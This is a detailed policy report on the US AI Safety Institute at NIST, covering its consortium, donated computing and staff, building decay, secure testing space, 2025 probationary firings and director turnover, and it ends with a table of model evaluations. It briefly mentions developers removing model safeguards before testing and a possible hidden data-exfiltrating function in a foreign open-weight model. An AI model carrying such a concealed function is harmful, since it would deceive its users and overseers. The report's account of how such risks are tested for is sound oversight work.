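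Members first met in person at the University of Maryland in December 2024, ten months after the launch, NIST reported. The founding notice had promised "open and transparent" work, but by the end of May 2026 NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. NIST published draft guidance on some of the consortium's subjects in 2024, but it is unclear how much of it came from members.

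NIST had stopped accepting new letters of interest by June 2025. On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium, reopened applications and shifted its focus towards measurement, innovation and the adoption of AI. It expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, which suggests that little had been happening before then. The agency planned six task groups:

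- one on testing and evaluation, which will write early drafts of standards for private standards bodies to develop further;
- one on annotating AI risks, which will support NIST's separate ARIA testing programme;
- one on evaluation methods, which will look for gaps and open questions across the field;
- one on the weaknesses of generative AI, which will work with the intelligence agencies' research arm to make language models safer for intelligence analysis;
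- one on documentation, which will write templates for describing datasets, models and tests;
- one on chemical and biological security, which NIST is restarting from the original consortium.

Of these, only the chemical and biological group clearly matches the institute's national-security testing, though the group on evaluation methods could help indirectly. The consortium began as part of the institute but now mostly serves NIST as a whole.

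Advice on standards does not replace the work of testing a model. A consortium member might help decide which chemistry questions to ask or how testers should record their methods, but the institute still has to put the questions to an unreleased model and interpret the answers before the developer releases it. NIST requires members who publicise their participation to state that NIST "does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium". Separate groups may do national-security research, but NIST will choose their participants and set extra security requirements, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider*.

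Managing the consortium's members takes staff time. Each member must name all its participants in its agreement with NIST, including anyone who helps informally. If a member adds someone to its team, NIST has to amend the agreement before that person can take part. NIST also screens applicants and reviews articles that members want to publish about the consortium. If each of 280 members contributed two hours of work a week, the total would equal that of 14 full-time employees, but NIST would have to coordinate at least 280 people to use it.

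The institute can get more specialised help by signing an agreement with a single organisation. In March 2026 it began working with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. Such methods might, for example, let the institute test a company's model on secret questions without the company seeing them, which would address a difficulty in classified testing.

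### Help from the companies under test

The developers' most valuable contribution is access to their models. The institute cannot buy an unreleased model, so a larger budget could not replace this access. Developers also do some of the preparation for a test when they remove safeguards before handing over a model. They may supply free computing, usage credits and engineers' time too, but NIST has not published figures for these. On IFP's assumptions, the institute would have about $680,000 a year for computing, so a developer that ran its own model for free could save it a significant part of that sum.

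Companies also benefit from helping the institute, since a government test is partly a free expert review of their product. The 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also cover joint research on measuring and reducing risks, according to NIST.

A company can end this help by withholding its next model from the institute, and the public may not find out quickly. Transformer reported that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explaining why. Two people familiar with the institute's work said it was still testing models, so the removal does not show that the agreements had lapsed.

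### The dispute over outside research awards

NIST also planned to pay outside groups for AI safety research. On 14 December 2023, before the institute had an appropriation, three Democrats and three Republicans on the House Science Committee wrote to NIST's director about the plan, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023). Two of them, Obernolte and Stevens, later tried to get the institute more money, so the letter did not reflect general hostility to its work.

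The members questioned whether the research was good enough to pay for. They wrote that AI experts disagreed significantly about how to define and measure safety. In a footnote, they criticised a report on AI and biological risks by RAND, a think tank, as an example of work that fell short on peer review. The letter did not name the groups that might receive awards. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* cited two unnamed people, an AI researcher and someone who worked on AI policy at a large technology company, who said RAND was one of them. A later version of the article included a response from a RAND spokeswoman, Erin Dick, who said the committee had misrepresented the think tank.

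NIST spokesperson Jennifer Huergo confirmed that the agency had received the letter and said it would "respond through the appropriate channels", according to a Wired article republished by AIPressRoom. On 19 December NIST asked outside experts and companies for advice on standards for evaluating and red-teaming models. Wired could not establish whether the request responded to the letter. It is unclear whether RAND ever received an award.

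There were practical reasons to consider RAND. The Institute for Law & AI counts RAND among the federally funded research centres, which it regards as probably the government's most accessible source of outside AI security experts because they have existing contracts and many staff with clearances. A public competition with independent reviewers would have let RAND apply while addressing much of the committee's concern about quality.

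### Whether donated help affects findings

Three months after the letter, a Washington Post article raised the opposite concern, about resources coming into the institute. According to Best of AI's summary, the article described NIST as short of money and potentially vulnerable to industry influence, with companies such as Amazon and Microsoft providing resources for the institute. These may have been consortium contributions, which NIST expected of every member. The summary gives no amounts and does not mention any findings altered by the companies.

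A company could influence the AI Safety Institute's work without asking anyone to alter a score. The institute might soften a harsh finding because it wants access to the developer's next model. A consortium member might argue for test methods that suit its own products. An expert hired from a company might still own its shares. The Institute for Law & AI considers federal conflict-of-interest rules a serious obstacle to recruiting people for short periods, so tighter safeguards would probably leave the AI Safety Institute with fewer borrowed experts.

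Access to models is the most serious of these problems because the institute has no other supplier. It does not have this problem with open-weight Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it evaluated in April 2026, according to NIST. If the need for access makes the institute more lenient, American developers would benefit and DeepSeek would not, which could distort the comparisons between American and Chinese models that the administration has asked for. The institute's agreements also allow testing after release, so it could partly check what it receives by comparing the public model with the earlier version and looking for unexplained differences.

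The risk from the consortium is probably smaller, since its members include competitors, universities and non-profit groups that can object to a self-serving proposal. Oduro doubts that these groups still have much influence, because she thinks technology companies have so much over the institute. The loss of the society group supports her argument that NIST gave social harms a lower priority, but it does not show that a company requested the change.

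There is no public evidence that donated resources, borrowed staff or consortium members have changed any of the institute's results. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that some critics of the institute's closer ties with the White House feared it might alter or mute its findings in deference to technology companies. They described this as a risk and did not point to a known case.

Outsiders would find it hard to detect such a case, because developers receive their results in confidence and the institute has stopped publishing its assessments. If the institute resumes publication, it could disclose in each report what the developer supplied, which safeguards the developer removed, and whether the developer saw or commented on a draft. It could do this without revealing the company's secrets.

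## Buildings, computing and secure space

Many of NIST's buildings date from the 1950s and 1960s and are in poor repair. Outside experts have documented serious damage to NIST's laboratory research as a result. The effect on AI testing is probably much smaller, because the institute's staff can test a model on a remote computer from almost any office. They still need computing power, and secure rooms for classified tests.

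### The condition of NIST's campuses

*Technical Assessment of the Capital Facility Needs* (2023) is the fullest study of NIST's two main campuses, in Gaithersburg, Maryland, and Boulder, Colorado. At the direction of Congress, NIST commissioned it from the National Academies, private non-profit bodies that advise the government on science. A committee of a dozen people examined NIST's project documents and cost estimates, visited its sites and spoke to laboratory staff.

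The committee found that 63 percent of the research buildings and 69 percent of the other buildings failed the Commerce Department's standard for acceptable condition. These percentages use NIST's own scoring method, which differs from the usual federal one and counts the backlog of repair projects. The committee accepted the method but thought it missed some problems, such as laboratories that cannot keep the steady temperature and humidity their work requires. Staff estimated that bad facilities reduced their efficiency by 10 to 40 percent, and typically by 20 percent.

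Small changes in temperature, humidity or vibration can spoil a precise measurement, and the worst building failures at NIST also destroyed equipment. *Study sounds alarm on decaying NIST facilities* (Thomas, 2023) reports that power outages ruined a $6 million electron microscope and water leaks ruined another worth $2.5 million. Federal News Network's *Leaky roofs, power outages are symptoms of deferred maintenance at NIST* puts the total damage from a roof leak, including a microscope, at $2.5 million and reports that the leak stopped work for six months. Another leak permanently degraded a $10 million facility for a Kibble balance, which measures mass with extreme precision.

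The committee endorsed a draft NIST plan to repair and modernise the campuses over 12 years. *Deficient Facilities Adversely Affect National Institute of Standards and Technology's Mission* (Blatt, 2023) puts the cost at $300 million to $400 million a year for construction and major renovation, plus $120 million to $150 million a year to stop further decay. The 12-year total is between $5.04 billion and $6.6 billion, according to Nextgov's *NIST Facilities 'Well Overdue' for Modernization, Report Says*. Returning the buildings to their original condition would cost $834 million, but many of the laboratories would still be unsuitable for modern measurement. The low end of the combined annual cost, $420 million, is 42 times the AI Safety Institute's usual appropriation.

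In January 2024 a second National Academies panel reached similar conclusions about four divisions of NIST's physics laboratory in Boulder. One division works at JILA, a quantum research centre at the University of Colorado. Its leaders said $200 million for new construction and renovation would barely bring JILA up to the standard of its international peers (Taylor, 2024, *Decaying Facilities Threaten NIST's Physics Labs, Panel Finds*). In another division, outages threatened long experiments in one laboratory, so NIST installed an automatic alert that called staff in at any hour to reset the equipment. The panel also concluded that the buildings were putting off job candidates, especially the strongest.

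The Washington Post linked these conditions to the government's AI plans in March 2024. It interviewed more than a dozen people, including current and former employees, who described black mould, leaks, floods, repeated blackouts and unreliable internet connections, according to a summary by the Daily Caller News Foundation. Both former employees quoted in the summary had left NIST in 2018. One of them, former acting director Kent Rochford, had served on the committee behind the 2023 study, so the article and the study are not fully independent. The White House replied that NIST was not doing its AI work in any of the buildings the article described.

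### How far the buildings limited AI testing

The White House had a political reason to play down the problem, but its reply is plausible. A tester sends questions to a model on a remote server and records the answers. The server can be hundreds of miles from Gaithersburg, unaffected by dust or humidity in a NIST laboratory. A power cut may wipe out all the work on a physics experiment that needs weeks of stable conditions, but it doesn't damage the model, and the tester can usually run the questions again.

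By late 2025 NIST was advertising institute jobs in Washington and San Francisco, not in Gaithersburg or Boulder, so new testers could avoid most of the conditions that the National Academies described. It is less clear where the institute's first employees worked in 2024.

Poor buildings could still affect testers directly through power cuts, bad networks, a lack of offices and difficulty recruiting. There is good evidence that NIST has had all four problems, but none of it is specifically about the institute.

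Office space was a problem at NIST before the institute existed. In November 2022 Locascio, NIST's director, had to leave her office because NIST had largely shut the main administrative building in Gaithersburg, which normally holds about 500 people. She was still "camping out in different places" three months later, Thomas reported. A staff of a few dozen needs much less room and can move more easily.

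Network failures would matter more, because testers need a connection to reach a remote model. The Post's sources complained about the internet, and the National Academies noted that NIST's computer infrastructure also had a significant maintenance backlog. Boulder lost power about once a month, and the utility plant in Gaithersburg could not supply backup power to the laboratories. These problems could delay a test shortly before a model's release, but there is no public evidence that they did.

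Both National Academies panels concluded that bad facilities made it harder to recruit scientists, but they were mostly considering people who need laboratories. Officials who discuss the institute's recruitment have blamed private-sector pay instead.

NIST's buildings also affect the institute's budget indirectly. NIST pays to operate them through an internal charge on its spending, including spending from the research account that funds the institute. According to the National Academies, NIST has had to cover more of its building operations this way over 20 years. Some of the institute's $10 million therefore presumably pays for running the campuses, but NIST does not appear to have published the amount. IFP's estimate of $350,000 per employee probably allows for such costs.

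NIST pays for major repairs from a separate construction account, so they do not directly reduce the money for testers. Repairs and AI compete earlier, when Congress divides a limited sum among NIST's accounts. The Biden administration requested large FY2025 increases for both, as Taylor reported from a House hearing in May 2024, but received neither.

### Construction funding, 2024 to 2027

Congress gave NIST $130 million to maintain its campuses in FY2023, then cut that to roughly $88 million in FY2024, the first budget it passed after the National Academies called for much more. At the May 2024 hearing, Zoe Lofgren said Congress had "not funded any real solutions" to the maintenance backlog and that the state of the buildings was endangering some staff.

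The following amounts are in millions of dollars. "Local projects" are construction earmarks.

| Fiscal year | NIST's own campuses | Local projects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, enacted | about 88 | about 80 | about 168 |
| 2025, enacted | about 88 | 0 | about 88 |
| 2026, enacted | 128 | about 258 | 385.9 |
| 2027, House committee | 87.8 | apparently none | 87.8 |

The figures for 2024 are estimates. NIST received $380 million that year outside its research account. If its manufacturing programmes got $212 million of this, as they did in FY2026, that left $168 million for construction. The same subtraction for FY2025 gives about $88 million, which matches the figure implied by the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Fiscal Year 2026 Appropriations Bill*. The $80 million difference is the money for local projects, which Congress left out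 in FY2025.

For FY2026 Congress raised funding for NIST's own campuses by $40 million, to $128 million. That is within the range the National Academies recommended for maintenance alone, but it leaves nothing for the $300 million to $400 million a year they recommended for construction and renovation. Two-thirds of the construction account was earmarked for local projects, and NIST cannot spend that money on itself. NIST officials complained in 2023 about having to administer and audit such projects without any overhead money, so earmarks can also take up employees' time.

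The House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) recommends $87.758 million for construction, $298.139 million (77 percent) less than in FY2026. Most of the reduction comes from leaving out local projects. Funding for NIST's own campuses would fall by about $40 million, or 31 percent, and would no longer cover the recommended maintenance. That $40 million equals four years of the institute's appropriation, so moving a small share of the repair budget could pay for much more AI testing, if Congress chose to do so.

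### Computing owned, rented and donated

NIST owns a computing system for AI research called enki, which it bought in FY2018 for $2 million. It has 13 machines with four V100 graphics chips each, according to NIST's *Computation Platform for AI/ML* (2019). The 52 chips have 832 gigabytes of memory in total, about as much as six of Nvidia's newer H200 chips, so enki is poorly suited to testing the largest current models. It is unclear whether the institute has ever used enki.

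According to NIST, the institute evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 on H200 and B200 chips in the cloud. Testers repeated one of the developer's benchmarks to check that they had set the model up correctly. They also limited how much computing the model could use, to 1 million weighted tokens on two benchmarks and 500,000 on a third. Weighted tokens are a count based on the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Such limits control costs and make models easier to compare, but a low limit can stop a model before it solves a problem, so a tester with little computing could underestimate what the model can do. Nothing indicates that the institute chose these limits to save money.

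There seems to be no public figure for what the institute pays to rent chips. At an assumed cloud price of $4 an hour per chip, the $680,000 a year that the institute would have for computing under IFP's assumptions would rent about 19 chips around the clock. A large open-weight model may need eight or more chips, so the institute could run about two such models at a time. That would be enough to test Chinese models one after another, but long agent tests and automated attacks on several models at once would quickly use up that capacity.

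In March 2024 Amazon was contributing $5 million in computing resources to the institute, and Microsoft was offering teams of engineers, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's summary of the Post article. Amazon's contribution was worth half the institute's annual appropriation, or more than seven times the $680,000. It is unclear how many years the contribution covered or how much of it the institute used.

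The institute's loan from the Technology Modernization Fund may also have paid for computing, but the fund does not publish the share that did. By April 2026 the fund had transferred the full $10 million and NIST had committed $6.23 million of it, according to the fund's *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future*. NIST had not yet committed the other $3.77 million, so some of the loan could have lasted into FY2027, even if its main effect was in earlier years. The fund also lists a "repayment status" of 20 percent, which could mean that NIST had repaid $2 million or that it owed that much.

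The House committee's report for FY2027 encourages NIST to support advanced computing centres at universities, in partnership with industry and the national laboratories. It does not specify an amount of funding for the centres or mention access to them for the institute.

### Secure space for models and secrets

When a developer runs an unreleased model on its own servers, the institute does not have to store the model's trained parameters, the part a thief would most want. It still has to protect its login details, test questions and results. Because the developer's computers receive every question, weapons-related tests of a model cannot include classified information unless the government has approved those computers to handle it.

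For a classified test, the developer has to make the model available on an approved network. Otherwise the testers have to write unclassified questions about the same subject, which may miss the most important details. Open-weight models are easier to handle because the institute can copy them onto a secure computer without the developer's help. Keeping that computer off the internet would also prevent any hidden function in a foreign model from sending data out.

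Employees cannot do classified work at home or at a borrowed desk, so a flood or a long power cut could stop classified tests even while unclassified testing continued elsewhere. New secure rooms could also need construction money, and NIST already has too little for its existing buildings. Classified work is probably where poor buildings could restrict AI testing most, but there is no public evidence that they have.

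There also seems to be no public record of whether the institute has its own secure rooms, or what they cost. If it has none, it depends on the other agencies in its TRAINS task force. The Senate committee wanted secure environments for testing foreign models in FY2026, but on IFP's assumptions, the $6 million the committee recommended would have paid for about 13 employees and some computing, with little left to build or equip secure rooms.

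The executive order of June 2026 may reduce the institute's need for new secure rooms. It set up a separate classified assessment of advanced models, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. The NSA, which chooses the models, already works with classified information, so it could host some of the most sensitive tests. That would save the institute the cost of building its own space, but the institute would need the NSA's permission to take part.

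## Threatened firings and changes of director, 2025 to 2026

In February 2025, two weeks after the institute's first director left, news reports suggested that it was about to lose most of its staff. The Trump administration then dismissed far fewer people, and apparently none of the testers. Over the next 21 months, the institute had a director for only about three months and an acting head or no head for the rest.

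### Why a new office is exposed

New federal employees serve a probationary period, which usually lasts one year but can last two. Recently promoted employees can also be on probation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025). Under the rules in force in early 2025, an agency could dismiss a probationer for poor work or conduct by giving written notice of the reasons. Most longer-serving employees were entitled to 30 days' warning, a chance to reply and an appeal to an independent board. Probationers could appeal only on a few grounds, such as dismissal for partisan political reasons.

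An agency that lays off staff to save money must normally give 60 days' notice and consider each person's length of service, performance and veteran status. Dismissing probationary employees for their performance avoids those steps, so an administration that wanted a smaller workforce could cut them fastest, however useful their work was.

Meyer (2025) reported in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* that most of the institute's staff were on probation. The share of staff on probation depends mainly on an office's age. An established laboratory that replaces a tenth of its staff each year has about a tenth in their first year at any time, while a new office may have nobody who has finished probation. Congress approved the institute's first $10 million in March 2024, so everyone hired with that money was still in their first year in February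 2025. People who had transferred from elsewhere in the government may have been safer.

An executive order Trump issued in April 2025 made probation riskier. Previously, employees kept their jobs automatically if they weren't dismissed before probation ended. The order introduced the written certification requirement that appears in the institute's job notices. The institute can therefore lose a good tester if a manager forgets the paperwork or the department withholds approval.

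### What was feared and what happened

On 19 February 2025, Axios reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people, or about 15 percent of its staff. Most of the jobs identified in the report were in the offices that carry out the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American semiconductor manufacturing and research. Axios described the institute as "gutted" but did not say how many institute jobs were at risk.

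Bloomberg Government reported more cautiously the same day that NIST might fire "as many as roughly 500" people and that the institute's staff "could also face cuts". Some employees had been told verbally to expect dismissal, but officials had not decided how many people to fire.

NIST carried out the firings on Monday, 3 March. According to Axios, it dismissed 73 probationary employees that week, 42 of them in the CHIPS offices and none of them technical staff. The table compares the February report with Axios's account.

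| | Feared on 19 February | Dismissed in the week of 3 March |
|---|---|---|
| NIST employees | 497 | 73 |
| Share of NIST's staff | About 15% | About 2% |
| CHIPS offices | 57% of staff working on incentives and 67% of those working on research | 42 people |
| Postdoctoral researchers | 74 | Apparently none |
| AI Safety Institute | "Gutted", with no number | No technical staff and no separate count |

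There seems to be no public count of institute employees among the 73. The number can't exceed the 31 people dismissed from outside the CHIPS offices, and it was probably much smaller. If none of them was technical, any institute employees dismissed were support staff, such as managers and operations specialists. IFP recommends one support employee for every six to ten technical ones, which would mean between two and five in an office of 20 to 30 people. Losing them could still slow the institute down, because somebody has to run hiring and manage the agreements with companies.

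Axios relied on unnamed sources for both the forecast and the final number, so the comparison depends on the accuracy of their information. The administration did not explain why it dismissed so few people. NIST's need for staff was probably one reason. Axios reported that the agency kept some CHIPS employees because it was still paying out money to companies.

Later losses are harder to measure. The administration also offered federal employees several months' pay to resign, but it is unclear how many of the institute's staff accepted. ABC News reported in November 2026 that the institute had "experienced departures", without giving a number or dates. Rough estimates put the institute at slightly over 20 staff in late 2025 and perhaps 30 technical staff in July 2026, which does not suggest a collapse between those dates. No comparable estimate exists for February 2025, so these figures do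 not show how many people left in the months after the firings.

### What the courts changed

By the time of the NIST firings, opponents had filed several lawsuits over the dismissal of probationary employees across the government. A group of states filed another, *Maryland v. Department of Agriculture*, on 6 March 2025, three days after the firings. A week later a federal judge found that agencies had probably carried out mass layoffs without giving state governments the required notice. He ordered several departments, including Commerce, to temporarily reinstate dismissed probationary employees. An appeals court suspended his order on 9 April, less than four weeks after he issued it.

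In September 2025, a judge in California ruled in *American Federation of Government Employees v. Office of Personnel Management* that the government's central personnel office had unlawfully directed agencies to fire probationary employees, but he did not order the agencies to rehire them. By then, many had found other work or their agencies had reorganised.

The court cases may make a future administration word dismissal notices more carefully, but they did little for an office that needs its testers at a particular time. If the institute had lost its technical staff, it could have missed a model's release even if a court had reinstated them within weeks. Some would probably not have come back. Axios noted in March 2025 that dismissed science and technology staff might not want to return because private employers were keen to hire them.

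### The administration's reasons and the critics' warnings

The administration may not have singled out the institute. It was dismissing probationary employees in many agencies as part of a drive to shrink the federal workforce, led by Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, and it gave no public reason specific to the institute. NIST did not respond to questions from Bloomberg Government or Meyer, and the Commerce Department did not respond to Meyer's.

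Trump had also abandoned Biden's emphasis on AI risk, which gave the institute's staff another reason to worry. Frazier suggested that supporters of the layoffs might see them as a way to speed up AI development by removing cautious employees. He objected that NIST mainly does technical work on policies that others set, so firing its experts would do little to change those policies. Consistent with his objection, Lutnick changed the institute's mission in June 2025 by issuing a statement, without replacing its technical staff.

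Lutnick's remarks also gave little support to closing the institute. At his confirmation hearing in January 2025, he praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI, according to Meyer. He said he favoured a "light-touch model" based on standards, as in cybersecurity. Using voluntary standards instead of regulation would still require staff to write them.

In their warnings, critics assumed that the cuts would go ahead as reported. Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, argued in the center's *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025) that probationary status was a poor guide to which staff NIST could spare, because the government had only recently begun serious work on AI safety and so most of its experts had only recently left the private sector. He asked the administration to exempt them and warned that the savings "would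 be trivial" compared with the harm to national security.

He was right about the savings. Closing the institute would have saved about $10 million a year, and dismissing five support employees about $1.75 million, at IFP's estimate of $350,000 each. The loss of expertise he feared did not happen on the scale he described. The institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and the number of developers with announced testing agreements had risen from two to five.

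Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the reported cuts "a gift to China". Four months later, in a response the group published, he welcomed the renamed institute. He said its new focus on security, model evaluation and foreign systems reflected an understanding that "innovation and security must go hand in hand", and he wanted Congress to give it enough resources and authority.

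Frazier's forecast was broader and harder to check. He wrote of losing "500 AI experts", which overstated the threat even then, because most of the CHIPS staff on the list were not there to work on AI. He also expected states to see the dismissals as a sign of federal weakness and regulate AI faster. As he acknowledged, states were already writing AI laws, so a later increase in state regulation would be weak evidence that the firings had an effect.

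Frazier's warning that AI experts would hesitate to take government jobs that no longer looked secure has held up better. The institute still cites a severe shortage of candidates in its hiring notices, and the new certification rule gives applicants less job security than before. But low pay would produce the same shortage, and nobody has published figures on how many candidates turned the institute down for either reason.

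The critics may also have helped prevent what they predicted. In the nearly two weeks between the reports and the dismissals, several groups asked the administration to spare NIST's AI staff. There is no public evidence that their appeals changed the decision.

### The 5 percent rule

The law in force during the March 2025 firings contained few detailed instructions from Congress. Lawmakers tried to limit such cuts in the FY2026 act. According to MeriTalk, the act requires an agency to get congressional approval before it reprograms money (shifts it from its approved purpose) in a way that cuts a programme's employees or funding by more than 5 percent. The same restriction applies to creating or eliminating programmes and to relocating offices or employees. Agencies also may not use "general savings", including money saved by reducing staff, to alter programmes that Congress has approved.

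For the institute, the effect depends on what counts as the programme:

- If the institute is a programme, NIST would need approval to cut two people from a staff of 20 to 30, since even two of 30 is nearly 7 percent.
- If the programme is all of NIST's AI work, budgeted at $56.0 million for FY2026, NIST could cut $2.8 million without approval. That is more than a quarter of the institute's appropriation.
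- If NIST as a whole were the programme, 5 percent of its roughly 3,400 employees would be 170 people, several times the institute's whole staff.

Congress funds the institute by name in its explanatory statement, which favours the first reading, but NIST's budget table has a single line for AI, which favours the second. The third reading is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the rule, but it shows that a percentage gives little protection to a tiny office inside a large agency.

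The plan reported in February 2025 to dismiss 497 people, about 15 percent of NIST's staff, would have broken the rule under any of these interpretations. The 73 dismissals that followed were about 2 percent of staff, so they would have broken it only if Congress applied the limit to smaller units, such as the CHIPS offices.

The rule does not prevent people from resigning or require NIST to replace them, so the agency can shrink without dismissing anyone. The rule also does not stop the Commerce Department from replacing a director, since the number of employees stays the same.

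The plan to move three senior officials to the White House, reported in October 2026, is a harder case. The three make up more than 5 percent of the institute's staff, and the rule restricts relocating employees as well as cutting staff. The stopgap law in force at the time generally carried forward the previous year's conditions. But if the officials stayed on the Commerce Department's payroll, the department could argue that it had not reprogrammed any money. There is no public sign that Congress has tested whether the rule applies.

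### From Kelly to Raman

No law creates the post of institute director, so the Commerce Department can fill it without a Senate vote. It can remove a director just as quickly. The table shows who has held the post.

| Period | Head of the institute | How the period ended |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to February 2025 | Elizabeth Kelly | She left 16 days after Trump took office |
| February 2025 to April 2026 | No permanent director announced | The department chose Collin Burns |
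| April 2026 | Collin Burns, for less than a week | The administration removed him |
| April to July 2026 | Chris Fall | He resigned |
| From July 2026 | Arvind Raman, acting, while also running NIST | Still acting director in November 2026 |

Kelly left the institute on 5 February 2025, according to Insurance Journal (2025). She had overseen its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and its contacts with similar bodies abroad. In her farewell post she called the institute's future "bright" and did not criticise the new administration. Laurie Locascio had stepped down as NIST's director at the start of the year to run the American National Standards Institute, a private body that coordinates standards. NIST and its AI institute both needed new leaders while the administration was deciding whom to dismiss.

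Craig Burkhardt, a lawyer who had previously worked for the Commerce Department, became acting director of NIST. Axios (2025) reported that federal law limited him to 210 days in that role, or until about August 2025. Trump had not yet nominated a permanent director. A June 2025 leadership slide from NIST (2025) lists seven officials below Burkhardt, six of them also acting. They included the chief financial officer, the chief counsel and the head of facilities, whose offices a small institute needs for its budget, agreements with companies and space. The same presentation announces the institute's new name but identifies no head for it.

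In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, but he was gone within days. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon because it had refused to let the military use its technology without restrictions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk".

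The department did not give that reason. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department chose someone else. An official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to "move in a different direction". On that account, he never fully took office. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* and MeriTalk count him as a former director. The disagreement makes little practical difference, since he could not have run anything in a few days.

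Burns's removal also makes recruitment harder. The people who know the most about testing advanced models have often worked for the companies that build them. If a past job at a company that has fallen out with the government can disqualify a director, candidates from other developers have to consider whether their company will be next. Kratsios's proposal for tours of duty depends on recruiting these people. Burns also had an ordinary conflict of interest, because he would have overseen tests of two former employers' models. But the department could have kept him out of those decisions, and it does not appear to have cited the conflict as its reason for removing him.

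His replacement, Chris Fall, had led the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and later spent more than three years at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Immediately before his appointment he was advising the deputy commerce secretary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). He knew how to manage federal laboratories, but his doctorate was in neuroscience and his career had not been in AI testing. The institute's technical staff could supply that knowledge. Burns would have known more about AI testing but had less experience of government.

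Fall resigned after about three months. The department confirmed his departure on 20 July 2026 without explaining it. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his appointment had always been temporary. In its April statement, as Mitchell quoted it, the department called him "the next Director" and did not describe the post as temporary. Both accounts could be true if the department had kept the arrangement private, but the later one also made an abrupt departure look planned. CSIS (2026), a Washington think tank, announced on 13 October that Fall had joined it as a vice president.

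Raman, formerly Purdue University's dean of engineering, became the institute's acting director three weeks after becoming director of NIST. NIST (2026) announced his confirmation as NIST director on 6 July. The institute's few dozen staff are about 1 percent of the workforce he manages, so he has little reason to spend most of his week on them.

The Commerce Department said in July that it expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks" and that Raman had already been reviewing candidates. In early November, almost 16 weeks later, the institute still had no permanent director, according to ABC News.

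The department had also divided authority over the institute. In April 2026 Lutnick invited Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, both from outside the department, to co-manage it, according to The Information's reporting as relayed by CNA. Fall took over the same month. MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, temporarily replaced Cairncross in November. Clayton also leads Trump's Super Intelligence Force. It is unclear whether he inherited Cairncross's role at the institute, which would be at least his fourth responsibility.

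### What a vacancy delays

The institute continued its routine work when it had no director. Between Kelly's departure and Burns's appointment, it advertised for researchers and signed its agreement with the General Services Administration. The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI were announced in May 2026, weeks after Fall arrived, so employees had probably negotiated much of them beforehand. After Fall left, the institute helped to issue the incident-response practices in October.

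Work that requires someone with authority to speak for the institute is the most likely to suffer. The best example is from Fall's short term, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 because it was worried about their ability to carry out cyberattacks. *Who is Chris Fall?*, in Financial Express, cites a Politico report that Fall handled discussions with senior Anthropic executives on restoring access. The department lifted the controls after about two weeks according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, or nearly three weeks according to NDTV. Besides testers who can measure whether a safeguard works, a company needs an official who can tell it what the government will accept and how soon.

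Almost four months passed between Kelly's departure and Lutnick's announcement of the institute's new name and mission on 3 June 2025. During that time the staff did not know whether the government still wanted their work. The vacancy only partly explains the delay, since a new administration would have reviewed the mission even if Kelly had stayed. But it left nobody with her standing to argue for the institute during the review.

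Two other setbacks began while Fall was in charge, so the absence of a director cannot explain them. The institute stopped publishing its model assessments in June 2026. In early July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. Commerce and Homeland Security were named as participants but the institute was not, although cyber testing is one of the institute's main tasks. A director who lacks the White House's confidence may have little more influence than an acting one.

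CNA reported that a White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department as a reason to move the institute's leaders closer to the president's staff. This suggests that the divided management caused delays of its own, but the account comes from one side in a contest over who controls the institute, and the official gave no example of a delayed decision.

The current vacancy may have its longest effect on budget planning. The Commerce Department was due to send its FY2028 request to the White House before the end of September 2026, a little over two months after Fall resigned. Raman had to decide what to request for every NIST programme, including several the administration wanted to cut. A full-time director could have argued for the institute alone. Any money Raman did not request for the institute in those weeks would be difficult to add until Congress takes up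 the FY2028 budget in 2027.

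## What the institute tested and how far it could be trusted

The institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but most have no public report. The table lists its main published assessments and one test that a company publicly credited to it. The institute had no access deadline for models listed as open weights.

| Date | Model | Tested with | Subjects | Access | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
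| Oct–Nov 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | UK and Singapore institutes | Mathematics, reading, languages | Open weights | A trial run of joint testing |
| Nov 2024 | Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | UK institute | Biology, cyber, software and AI development, safeguards | A "limited period" before release | With software tools, beat human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences |
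| Dec 2024 | OpenAI's o1 | UK institute | Biology, cyber, software and AI development | A "limited period" before release | Solved 45% of 40 hacking challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model |
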